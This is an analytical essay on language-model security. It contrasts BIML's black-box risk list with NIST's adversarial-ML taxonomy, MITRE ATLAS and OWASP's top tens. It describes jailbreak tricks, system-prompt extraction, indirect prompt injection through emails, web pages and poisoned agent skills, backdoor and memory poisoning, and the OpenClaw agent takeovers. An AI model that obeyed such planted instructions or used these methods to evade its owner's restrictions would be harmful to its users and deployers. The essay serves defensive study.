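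Building a model from scratch would avoid the black box, but hardly any company can do it. BIML's report estimates that GPT-4 cost $63 million. McGraw told Farrow that this figure came from "fishing around a lot", because OpenAI had stopped publishing such details, and mentioned another estimate of at least $100 million. The training set has 1.4 trillion items in one of McGraw's interviews and 14 trillion in another. These discrepancies make BIML's numbers unreliable, but they also support its complaint, because people who study these models for a living had to guess at basic facts.

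Newcomers also lack data, a situation McGraw calls "data feudalism." The first suppliers collected text from an open web, but the owners of large collections have since restricted access to them. Farrow noted that this could have a benefit, because a closed collection is less exposed to recursive pollution.

Training a bought model further does not help much either. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) warned in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. McGraw told TechTarget that additional training by the buyer only hides the black-box risks further, and that open models have these risks too. The download of an open model often contains only the parameters, which do not show what text the model was trained on, although having them lets the buyer test the model more thoroughly and keep the same version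 for as long as it likes. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* makes the broader point that two systems with similar capabilities can need different safeguards because they were built and deployed differently.

In the press release *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) accuses suppliers of hiding 23 critical risks in a black box. BIML is persuasive about what buyers don't know, but less persuasive about why. Dark Reading reports that developers evaluate their data only shallowly because there is too much of it, which is a less sinister explanation. If so, suppliers don't know about some of the risks either, and opening the black box would mainly show that nobody had looked for them.

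Most buyers also probably could not manage these risks if they had the chance. The insurer has no staff to read trillions of words. Companies routinely leave such work to suppliers and rely on contracts, audits and certificates for some assurance that it is done properly. BIML is right that the insurer had neither its own access to the training data nor a competent auditor with access, but of the two, the auditor might serve it better.

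Even though the model is a black box, the insurer can require a member of staff to approve every payment, which limits the damage from a wrong answer whether the cause was poisoned data, a bad encoding or a clever prompt. This is the approach of BIML's own 2020 design principles. It works less well when the answer itself causes harm, such as when a customer believes bad advice about a deadline, and it would not protect against a lawsuit over who owns the training data.

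### What BIML asks regulators to require

At NDSS, a security conference, McGraw presented the 23 risks as "screaming out for regulation", which he admits is an odd position for somebody of his views. For each risk, the report suggests to regulators how to manage it or at least how to see inside the model. McGraw compares the idea to the label on a can of food. The supplier would state what went into the model and how it fine-tuned the result, so that a buyer could question the use of a source such as Reddit.

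Besides a label, BIML wants suppliers "held accountable for the risks they have brought into the world", and it wants regulators to start with foundation models and turn to their users afterwards. It considers it folly to control how people use language models without controlling how suppliers design and build them. A label informs the buyer, liability gives the supplier a reason to reduce harm, and a design rule would specify what the supplier has to change. Most of McGraw's concrete examples in interviews concern the label, which is the easiest of the three to write into law and probably the weakest.

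The argument for regulation is partly that the alternatives fail. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, McGraw ridicules government officials' belief that testers can make models safe by attacking them. He was also angry when the White House backed an event at the DEF CON conference for hackers to attack AI models. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, a co-author of the attack taxonomy that McGraw criticises, partly agreed. He told Dark Reading that practically all the available defences were "limited and incomplete", and that malicious prompts could eventually get past any set of rules.

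In the same article, Daryan Dehghanpisheh, president of the security company Protect AI, thought that someone who wanted to trick a model or steal from it would have easier options than attacking it directly, such as finding its engineers on LinkedIn and deceiving them. A law on training data would not stop that. BIML could correctly reply that many of the risks it lists need no attacker, but the case for the law would then rest more on harms such as pollution and bad advice than on security as most companies understand it.

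### Disclosure since 2024

Some governments have since adopted rules that resemble the food label. The European Union's AI Act has required suppliers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. The deadline for models already on the market is August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, suppliers list the main public datasets they used and the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A buyer could therefore learn that a supplier had used Reddit, but not which posts.

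California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system. The summary must cover where the data came from, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated by software. This last item is only partly relevant to recursive pollution, because a developer knows when it has generated text on purpose but may not know how much of the text it scraped came from other developers' chatbots.

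In early 2024, Decipher cited President Biden's executive order on AI as a sign that regulation was coming, though it noted that the order put little emphasis on language models and private datasets. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average was 37 in October 2023, rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell back to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers changed both the companies and the questions between editions, so part of the fall may come from harder questions. The differences between companies are more informative than the average. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal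 and stay in business, although its models compete in a different market from the best-known chatbots.

Suppliers disclose less mainly because of competition and safety. OpenAI cited both when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 and withheld the model's size, its hardware and how its dataset was constructed. Choosing and mixing data is expensive, and a rival could copy a detailed recipe for free. This competitive concern is a reason not to publish the recipe, but a supplier could still show it to a regulator or an auditor who has to keep it secret.

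The safety reason against disclosure is that it can help attackers. An attacker who wants to poison the next model would benefit from a list of the websites its supplier takes data from, particularly small ones with weak security. The risk seems real but modest for the largest sources, because anyone can guess that a language model was trained on Wikipedia. It grows as the list gets longer and more precise, but a precise list is also the most useful to buyers.

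More seriously, a list of sources may not lower any risk. McGraw conceded to Farrow that labelling the data would not explain how a model works, and would only give "some idea about what the machine became". That may be enough to help with data ownership, because an author who finds a pirated library on the list knows whom to sue, which gives the supplier a reason to use something else. A list of domains helps much less against poisoning, because an attacker can alter a few pages on a respectable site without changing the label. Nor would a list of sources prevent prompt manipulation, which happens after training.

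Food labels work because shoppers know roughly what sugar does to them and can buy a different product. Buyers of language models have few suppliers to choose from, and nobody can tell them how much harm a given share of Reddit text in the training data does. The law would be more useful if it also helped researchers measure that harm, for example by giving them access to the data of several models whose behaviour they could compare. *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) recommends cleaner training data together with good assurance processes, and warns that even these will not provide a meter for AI security.

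### How much depends on the "word predictor" account

McGraw told Farrow that language models do not understand, reason or think, and that they are "bag of word predictors". The 2023 column called them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from other researchers. "Bag of words" is loose even as a technical description, because the term normally means a method that ignores word order, and language models depend on word order. The larger problem is that the account dates from early 2024, and models have since become far better at mathematics, programming and other work that people ordinarily call reasoning. Models are still pretrained to predict text, but this turned out to be a poor guide to what they could learn to do.

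Improper use is the risk that depends most on the old account of language models as word predictors. In the interview, Farrow asks why anyone would use a language model for medicine, when medicine isn't about word prediction, and McGraw agrees. That argument would rule out medical use however well the model performed. A sounder argument is that a hospital should not use a model for diagnosis until somebody has tested it on diagnosis, under conditions like those on its wards. This standard would still have excluded most medical uses in 2024, but it could allow them later if test results were good enough.

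Recursive pollution depends on the account to some extent. BIML assumed that models would keep filling the web with confident errors, but more accurate models produce fewer of them. Rare cases could still be lost, because that loss comes from training on a narrowed sample, even if all the text is correct. Data debt, poisoning and data ownership hardly depend on the account. A model that reasons well can still have learned from a tampered page or a stolen book, and its buyer still can't inspect the data. Prompt manipulation does not depend on the account either, because the model receives instructions and untrusted text together.

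Other dangers are greater if language models do more than parrot their training data. The 2023 column compares models to parrots, but a few paragraphs later it describes a scenario in which someone uses machine learning to design a virus that spreads like COVID and stays hidden like rabies. A model that only repeated its training data would be little use for that. Overconfidence, which BIML listed among its whole-system risks in 2020, may also grow as models improve. Staff who find errors in an assistant's work every day will keep checking it, but they are likely to stop if it is wrong only once a month, and an error caused by poisoned data may then reach a customer.

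## The case for starting from attacks: NIST and MITRE ATLAS

BIML published a taxonomy of known attacks in May 2019, eight months before its risk analysis. McGraw dates the institute's founding to January 2019 and names the taxonomy as one of its three lines of research. The table gives an example from BIML's slides for each of the taxonomy's six categories.

| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
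|---|---|---|
| Data | Publish bogus data for a developer to collect | Extract details of the training data |
| Input | Concoct an input that breaks the model | Recover somebody's input from the model's output |
| Model | Hide malicious behaviour in an open-source model | Copy the model's behaviour or parameters |

In 2020, McGraw and colleagues mapped these attacks onto their nine components so that engineers could see which parts of a system each attack affects.

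Six categories are easy to remember, but each covers very different attackers. A stranger who puts false statements on a web page and an employee who edits the training labels are both manipulating data, but a company would need different controls to stop them. The names are also unsettled. BIML's slides give "model inversion" as another name for both data extraction and input extraction. A larger taxonomy can define its terms consistently and record what each attacker must know and be able to do.

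### How NIST classifies an attack

NIST published the current final edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. It classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

NIST divides systems into predictive ones, such as a spam filter, and generative ones, such as a chatbot. An attacker may act during training or after deployment. Three of the attacker's goals come from ordinary computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system properly, an attack on integrity makes it produce the results the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy reveals information about the data or the model. Generative systems have a fourth, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions set by the system's owner.

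Misuse is an odd category because it depends on the model owner's rules. Asking a model how to pick a lock is ordinary use if the owner allows it. It becomes an attack if the owner has trained the model to refuse and the user disguises the request to get an answer.

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs after deployment or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. This is realistic for malware, because anyone can upload a file to a public scanning service, where antivirus software labels it. The four capabilities for generative systems are control of training data, control of the model, control of resources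 that the model will read, such as web pages, and the ability to send queries.

An attack is "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, "black-box" if the attacker has almost none, and "gray-box" if the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. BIML's black-box risks are named for what the buyer, rather than the attacker, cannot see, so a supplier's own employee could make a white-box attack on a model that is a black box to its customers.

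Vassilev and colleagues index the attacks under five headings:

| Heading | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data, clean-label and model poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Evasion, including black-box evasion; targeted, backdoor, clean-label and model poisoning | Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection; misaligned outputs |
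| Privacy | Model extraction; data reconstruction; membership inference; property inference | Extraction of data and prompts; membership inference; training data attacks; backdoor poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection; leaks from user interactions; compromise of connected resources |
| Misuse | None | Direct prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

The index has 23 distinct attacks, several of which appear more than once because they serve more than one goal. The scheme isn't entirely consistent, because "supply chain" is a route into a system rather than a goal, and "misaligned outputs" is a result. The index also has clerical problems. It omits two labels used in the body of the text, one for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection and one for a variety of those attacks. In June 2025, NIST noted in its online record of the edition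 by Vassilev and colleagues that the index's first page contains an error.

### Attacks on predictive systems

An evasion attack gives a trained model an adversarial example. For an image x, a white-box attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes the model's error on x + δ, while keeping δ small enough that a person won't notice it. Because the attacker has the model's parameters, they can use calculus to find which way to change each pixel. Projected gradient descent does this in many small steps and, whenever the total change exceeds the size limit, reduces it to fit.

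A black-box attacker can estimate the same directions by sending slightly different images and observing the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target, which often works because different models learn similar boundaries between classes. Researchers have also evaded models with physical objects, including printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition and stickers that keep a classifier from recognizing a road sign. Fraudsters have used simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else.

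Poisoning attacks happen during training, and the attacker's aim determines their form:

- **Availability poisoning** makes the model worse at everything. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate emails. A filter trained on it began to reject ordinary mail.
- **Targeted poisoning** changes the model's answer for a few chosen inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests may show nothing wrong.
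- **Backdoor poisoning** teaches the model to respond to a trigger. In the first example, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The finished classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen.
- **Model poisoning** changes the parameters directly. It is most common in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send updates to a central server, because a dishonest participant can send a malicious update.

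Energy-latency attacks work on a deployed model, using inputs that take unusually long to process. They need only the ability to send queries.

Membership inference is the easiest privacy attack to understand. The attacker wants to know whether one person's record was in the training data, perhaps because everybody in that data had a rare disease. Training lowers the model's error on the examples it uses, so the error tends to be lower on those records than on new ones. In the simplest attack, the attacker calculates the model's error on the record and concludes that the record was in the training data if the error is below the average for that data. In a more elaborate attack, the attacker trains thousands of imitation models, with and without particular records, and uses them to learn to tell the difference. Vassilev and colleagues report that the two attacks are about equally precise when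 the attacker can tolerate few false alarms, which suggests that a defender should first try the one that takes less computation.

Data reconstruction recovers the content of a record, and property inference reveals a property of the training set as a whole, such as the share of people in it with a certain characteristic. Model extraction copies the model. Attackers often use it to prepare for another attack, because a good copy lets them use the stronger white-box methods.

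### Attacks on generative systems

Most of these attacks also apply to language models, sometimes in a new form. Some publishers of training datasets distribute only a list of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, so anyone who later downloads the dataset gets the attacker's text. The publisher can defend against this by listing a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, for each file. Downloaders can then detect changes made after the hash was recorded, but not text that was already poisoned.

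The new attacks mostly concern prompts. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user. A jailbreak, meant to make a model produce something its owner has forbidden, usually exploits one of two weaknesses. The first is that models are trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and these aims can conflict. An attacker may tell the model to begin its answer with "Sure", for example, so that following this instruction makes it less likely to refuse. The second is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of the model's training. The model may understand a request in an uncommon language, or in an encoding such as base64, without having learned to refuse anything like it. Attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks by having one model write prompts, a second answer them and a third judge whether the answers are harmful.

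Direct prompting also serves other goals, such as extracting a model's hidden instructions. Researchers recovered more than 60% of these instructions in some combinations of model and dataset by using a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat everything in the conversation.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that tells a mail assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the user's address book, which would spread like a computer worm. They compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, because in both cases data and instructions travel through the same channel. Arce and colleagues warned about the same design fault in 2014, and Vassilev and colleagues found it by starting from the attacks.

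An agent runs a language model in a loop. It lets the model choose an action, such as opening a web page or running a program, and then feeds the result back to the model. A hijacked agent can do more harm than a hijacked chatbot because it may run the attacker's code, not just give a bad answer. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues gave agents only a short section and described research on their security as in its early stages.

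### Defences and their limits

NIST pairs the attacks with mitigations, many of which it acknowledges are weak. Vassilev and colleagues think three kinds of defence against evasion have proved resilient. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, but it takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This can provide a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the result, though usually only for some inputs. Formal verification tries to prove such properties by analysing the network itself, but does not yet scale to large models.

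Poisoning defences that filter out unusual training examples work better when the attacker controls a large fraction of the data than when the attacker adds a few examples that look normal. One research group has proved that defence against targeted poisoning is impossible in some settings.

Privacy attacks have the clearest mathematical defence, differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that its result hardly depends on any one person's record. Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible results, the probability of a result in that set from one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability from the other. A smaller ε gives more privacy. This bound directly limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a person's record is in the dataset. With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the people outside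 the dataset can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of those in it.

A small ε reduces accuracy, so in practice organisations choose larger values. Vassilev and colleagues report an ε of 19.61 for the 2020 US Census, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 300 million. That bound alone guarantees almost no protection. The real protection may be much better than this worst case, so they recommend auditing, in which the developer plants artificial records in the training data and measures how well an attack can detect them. Differential privacy also gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the records and not the model.

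The outlook for prompt injection is worse. Developers can train models to resist it, mark untrusted text, screen inputs and outputs with a second model, and ban users who attack the system, but Vassilev and colleagues still describe current models as highly vulnerable. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced its own mathematical proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST says the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

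Testing is still useful despite results like these, because an attack that exists in theory may be too hard for most people to find. But the results should change how defenders design systems. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious text will produce malicious output, and to limit what that output can do, for example by giving separate models different permissions. BIML gives much the same advice under the names of least privilege and compartments, although it started from system design.

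### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), NIST's first attempt at a taxonomy, was an October 2019 draft meant to help secure AI against deliberate manipulation. Four of its five authors worked for MITRE, which later launched ATLAS. The taxonomy's main headings are attacks, defences and consequences, according to the abstract reproduced by AI Standards Hub (2019).

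The draft never became a final report. In March 2023 NIST replaced it with a new draft by Oprea and Vassilev (2023), also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and published the final version in January 2024. There, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) arranged attacks by learning method, learning stage, and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, the scheme NIST still uses. This improved on the 2019 headings because a defender can use it to see which kind of access to take away.

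The 2025 edition kept that structure and added the numbered index, which lets organisations refer to the same attack without first agreeing on its name. It also replaced "abuse", the fourth goal for generative systems in the 2024 edition, with "misuse". One author came from the US government's AI institute, one from the UK government's, and two from Cisco, which had bought the AI security company Robust Intelligence.

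NIST said in March 2025 that it planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the next version took nearly twenty months. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a public draft that concentrates on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. Comments are open until 18 December, so the 2025 edition remains the final one for now. The draft is again titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and its abstract describes the same hierarchy as before (Hamin, 2026). The most visible change in the abstract is that "AI systems" have become "SI systems", for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI in general. The agent index matters more, because it fills what had become the largest gap in the taxonomy.

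### ATLAS and the steps of an attack

Each NIST entry describes one kind of attack. Real intrusions usually combine several, along with ordinary hacking, and MITRE built ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) to describe the whole sequence. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave on ordinary computer networks.

The main page of ATLAS is a matrix. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's goal at one step, and the techniques for achieving it are listed below. The columns roughly follow the order of an attack. The attacker first gathers information and tools, gets into the system, gains access to the model and runs commands. The attacker then tries to stay in, gain more privileges, avoid detection, steal passwords, explore the system, move to other machines and collect data. In the last four columns, the attacker prepares the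 attack on the model, controls the compromised system from outside, takes data out and does damage. Attackers can skip steps or return to earlier ones.

Some techniques have sub-techniques. Prompt injection, for example, may be direct, indirect or triggered. In a triggered injection, the planted instructions take effect only after some later event. ATLAS also has mitigations, each linked to the techniques it counters, and case studies that break an attack into steps and give the tactic and technique for each step.

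ATLAS launched in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). MITRE imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK and added two, model access and the preparation of attacks on models. This borrowing is sensible because an intruder who wants a company's model may begin with a stolen password, like any other intruder. Security staff who already use ATT&CK also have little new to learn.

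The line between the two catalogues has since become less clear. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, includes its own AI-focused techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The attacker in that breach used AI as a tool, whereas ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems.

### A case study in ten steps

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging services. It can act without a person approving each action. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found a way to take over carelessly installed copies, and MITRE added the attack to ATLAS. PromptRiskDB's copy of the case record has ten steps, each using a different technique.

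The attack started with reconnaissance, in which O'Reilly searched the public internet for OpenClaw's control panels and found hundreds that their owners had left exposed. Opening one of them gave initial access. Two of the ten steps were credential access. OpenClaw's configuration file contained the passwords and keys for the other services it was connected to, and O'Reilly could read it. For execution, O'Reilly typed requests into the chat window, and the agent used its own skills to carry them out. MITRE (2026) records that this led to root access, meaning complete control, inside the container where the agent ran.

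No step required an adversarial example or any mathematics. A list of attacks on models alone would include little of this case, although the agent made it much worse because it held all the keys and followed instructions from anyone who typed them. A defender could have intervened at several points. A password on the control panel would have stopped the attack at the start, and if someone had got past it, keeping the keys out of the configuration file would have protected the connected services. Schell's observation that an enemy needs only one hole is true of getting in, but an attacker who needs ten steps can fail at any of them.

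### What MITRE has added for agents

Much of the recent growth in ATLAS comes from techniques for attacking AI agents. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in that version with the security company Zenity. Several involve poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, or using its own tools to send data out. Version 5.1.0 followed in November with 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026.

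MITRE updated ATLAS again in April and now releases updates monthly, so any count of its entries soon goes out of date. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project begun in 2024 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. Sixteen organisations contributed, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks.

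One of the early 2026 additions covers attackers who misuse the interfaces through which programs call AI services. Zenity contributed an accompanying case study, SesameOp, in which malware received its commands through OpenAI's service and its traffic looked like a company's normal use of AI. The attackers did not need to fool or damage a model, so the case would fall outside NIST's taxonomy, which leaves ordinary attacks on computer systems to other lists.

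Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has also graded each technique by the evidence that it works. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and attackers have used a "realized" one in a real incident. Users can filter the matrix by these grades, so a team with little time can start with the realized techniques.

O'Reilly's attack was one of four on OpenClaw that MITRE analysed within about two weeks. In another, researchers uploaded a poisoned skill, an add-on with a hidden malicious prompt, to the site where OpenClaw's users share skills. They exploited weaknesses in the site to make the skill look trustworthy, and users downloaded it more than 4,000 times in an hour. In the third, a researcher built a web link that took over the user's computer within milliseconds of a click. In the fourth, researchers at the security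 company HiddenLayer put instructions on a web page that made the agent run a program, which planted further instructions in the agent's future prompts. From then on, the agent followed commands from a remote server.

MITRE drew the four attacks as a single graph and looked for techniques that recurred. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls such techniques chokepoints on which adversaries rely. Four cases are little evidence for that claim, and all four came from security researchers, who look for striking new attacks and may have different habits from criminals. The graph is better evidence of OpenClaw's weaknesses than of how likely each attack is.

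The investigation produced seven new techniques and also identified weaknesses in OpenClaw's design. MITRE's table gives the weakness behind each technique, and many of these are flaws in the sense used in architectural risk analysis. OpenClaw stored text from web pages in the same memory as its owner's commands, with no record of which to trust. The same agent both read untrusted material and could delete files. MITRE recommends separating these functions and requiring human approval for dangerous actions. It had no mitigation yet for three of the techniques, including escape from the container to the host computer, and marked those entries as still under investigation.

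### Why start from attacks

Testers can carry out an attack once it has been described. Public software libraries implement the procedure for membership inference, for example, so a hospital can measure how much its model reveals about its training data before releasing it. MITRE is building similar tools for agents and chatbots. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that carry out prompt injection against a company's chatbot and let the tester choose the underlying model. A team can rerun such a script after every update to check whether a defence still works.

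Attacks also leave traces. Staff who know a technique can watch logs for signs of it, such as an agent reading its own configuration file and then contacting an unknown server. They can also share what they find. MITRE publishes ATLAS in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, and products such as ThreatQ import its techniques and case studies automatically. A bank that has seen an attack can therefore send another bank the technique number, and the second bank can search its own logs the same day. A company's design flaws are harder to share because they are specific to its systems and embarrassing to disclose.

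The common vocabulary helps even teams that have not been attacked. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports from consulting work that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. OpenClaw's developers have since organised their *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* around ATLAS, but they also needed diagrams of how data flows through the product.

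One argument for starting from attacks is that no organisation can fix everything. A company with two security engineers has to choose among BIML's 78 risks, and it seems reasonable to begin with what attackers have done to similar companies. If criminals are stealing keys from agents' configuration files this month, moving those keys is more useful than a long study of adversarial examples. This approach works best when attackers repeat themselves. It gives less guidance to a company with an unusual system or an opponent with the resources to invent new attacks.

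Naming an attacker's goals and abilities also makes a security claim precise.

The claim that a classifier is secure can't be tested unless it specifies an attack. For example, it is possible to prove or refute the claim that an attacker with full knowledge of the model can't alter its answer by changing an image by less than a given amount. Differential privacy gives a quantified claim of the same kind about membership inference.

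Precisely defined attacks have been most useful for showing that claims about defences were wrong. Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples and tested them against weak attackers. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting such examples, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 more defences with attacks designed for each one. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it. These failures support BIML's warning that withstanding known attacks proves little, but researchers exposed them by specifying an attacker's goals and abilities. BIML offers no comparable test for a risk such as overconfidence, so a team would find it hard to show that its system is free of that risk.

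## Lists and methods that combine risks with attacks

Many people who work on AI security see no need to choose between the two approaches. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, describe a threat as an abstract idea of what could go wrong, which many different attacks could bring about. In their view, a team that lists threats one at a time misses how an attacker could combine them. For example, someone who wants to fool a hospital's model may first have to break into an ordinary server to learn the model's parameters. Security engineers may know little about attacks on models, and machine learning specialists may not know how intruders move through a network, so Nagaraja and Bahsi want everyone to work from one picture of the system.

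Risk-based and attack-based work already overlaps. McGraw and colleagues mapped known attacks onto BIML's nine components, and MITRE recorded the weakness behind each new technique it found in OpenClaw. Other groups combine the two approaches more fully, either by putting risks and attacks in one list or by using several lists to analyse one system.

### Lists with both kinds of entry

In 2019 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft and colleagues published a list of 17 ways machine learning can fail, 11 of them intentional and six unintentional. An intentional failure involves an adversary who, for example, poisons the training data or steals the model. In an unintentional failure, the system does what its designers formally asked for, but the result is unsafe. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might learn to cover its camera.

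Dividing failures by intent helps a company decide who should respond, but it can put the same weakness in two categories. The list classifies adversarial examples as intentional failures and "natural" adversarial examples, which fool a model although nobody designed them to, as unintentional ones. Both can come from the same fragile model, and an engineer investigating a misread road sign may not be able to tell which kind it was.

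Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of failures in AI agents in April 2025. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that arose with agents from those that already affected other AI systems. The security failures include attacks, such as poisoning an agent's memory, and weaknesses, such as incorrect permissions. In the team's example, an attacker emails an instruction to an assistant, which stores it in memory and later forwards internal messages to the attacker. The attack requires both a malicious email and a design that lets a stranger's text into the memory.

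Google's risk map, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), is closer to BIML's approach. It places 15 risks on a diagram of an AI system's components, from data sources to the finished application. It marks where each risk enters, where it becomes apparent and where somebody can reduce it. For instance, poisoned text might enter from a public website and become apparent only in the model's answers. Marking these places separately makes it harder to confuse cause and effect. Google also notes which controls are for the company that makes a model and which are for the company that uses it, which matters to anyone who pays to use a model they can't inspect.

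### OWASP's ten entries

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes probably the best-known mixed list, a top ten for applications built on language models. The list's 2025 edition ranks prompt injection, an attack, first and excessive agency, a design weakness, sixth. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the weakness as one that allows damaging actions when a model's output goes wrong, whatever the cause. Typically, the developer has given the model functions it doesn't need, too many permissions, or freedom to take drastic steps without human approval.

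OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. It only needs to read messages, but the developer has chosen a plugin that can also send them. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for secrets and forwards them. A read-only plugin would have prevented the forwarding, even if the model had obeyed the instructions. OWASP's other remedies include least privilege, which is also one of BIML's ten principles, and "complete mediation", which means checking every request against the security rules. Both principles come from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder.

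In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its LLM Top 10, the first to check practitioners' votes against a record of incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that votes count for three quarters of the ranking and incidents for one quarter. OWASP does not sort its entries into attacks, weaknesses and consequences, but most fit one type better than the others.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Entry | Best fit | Reason for doubt |
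|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Attack | An honest user can cause it by accident |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Consequence | The underlying problem may be weak access control |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Weakness | Little doubt |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Weakness | It also covers attacks through a supplier |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Attack | Harmful data can also arrive without an attacker |
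| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Weakness | It began as denial of service, an attack |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Consequence | A model's tendency to invent facts is a weakness |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Consequence | It also makes other attacks easier |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Weakness | It also covers attacks on stored text |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Weakness | Little doubt |

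On this reading, the list has two attacks, five weaknesses and three consequences. Even prompt injection is not clearly an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that the term covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including input from a legitimate user. A user who pastes in a document without knowing that it contains instructions is not attacking anyone.

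Unbounded consumption was originally listed as denial of service, an attack that overloads a system. For the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) widened it into a risk that includes poor management of resources and unexpected costs, which a company can also cause itself. Hidden context exposure, called system prompt leakage in 2025, concerns text that a model receives but its user doesn't see, such as the developer's instructions and descriptions of tools. According to Invicti, OWASP now treats it as a risk that amplifies others, since an attacker who knows which tools an agent has can write a better injection.

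In December 2025, OWASP published a separate top ten for agentic applications. The older list applies when a model is one part of an application, and the newer one applies when the model takes actions, uses tools and keeps memory between sessions. The newer list also mixes different kinds of entries, including the hijacking of an agent's goals (an attack), insecure communication between agents (a weakness) and cascading failures (a consequence).

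### One email under three headings

Critics say that mixed lists blur causes with effects and count the same problem more than once. In the email assistant example, the attacker's message is a prompt injection, the plugin's ability to send mail is excessive agency, and the theft of secrets is a disclosure of sensitive information, so one incident falls under all of the top three entries. A manager who scored each entry separately and added the scores would overstate the danger, as with BIML's overlapping entries.

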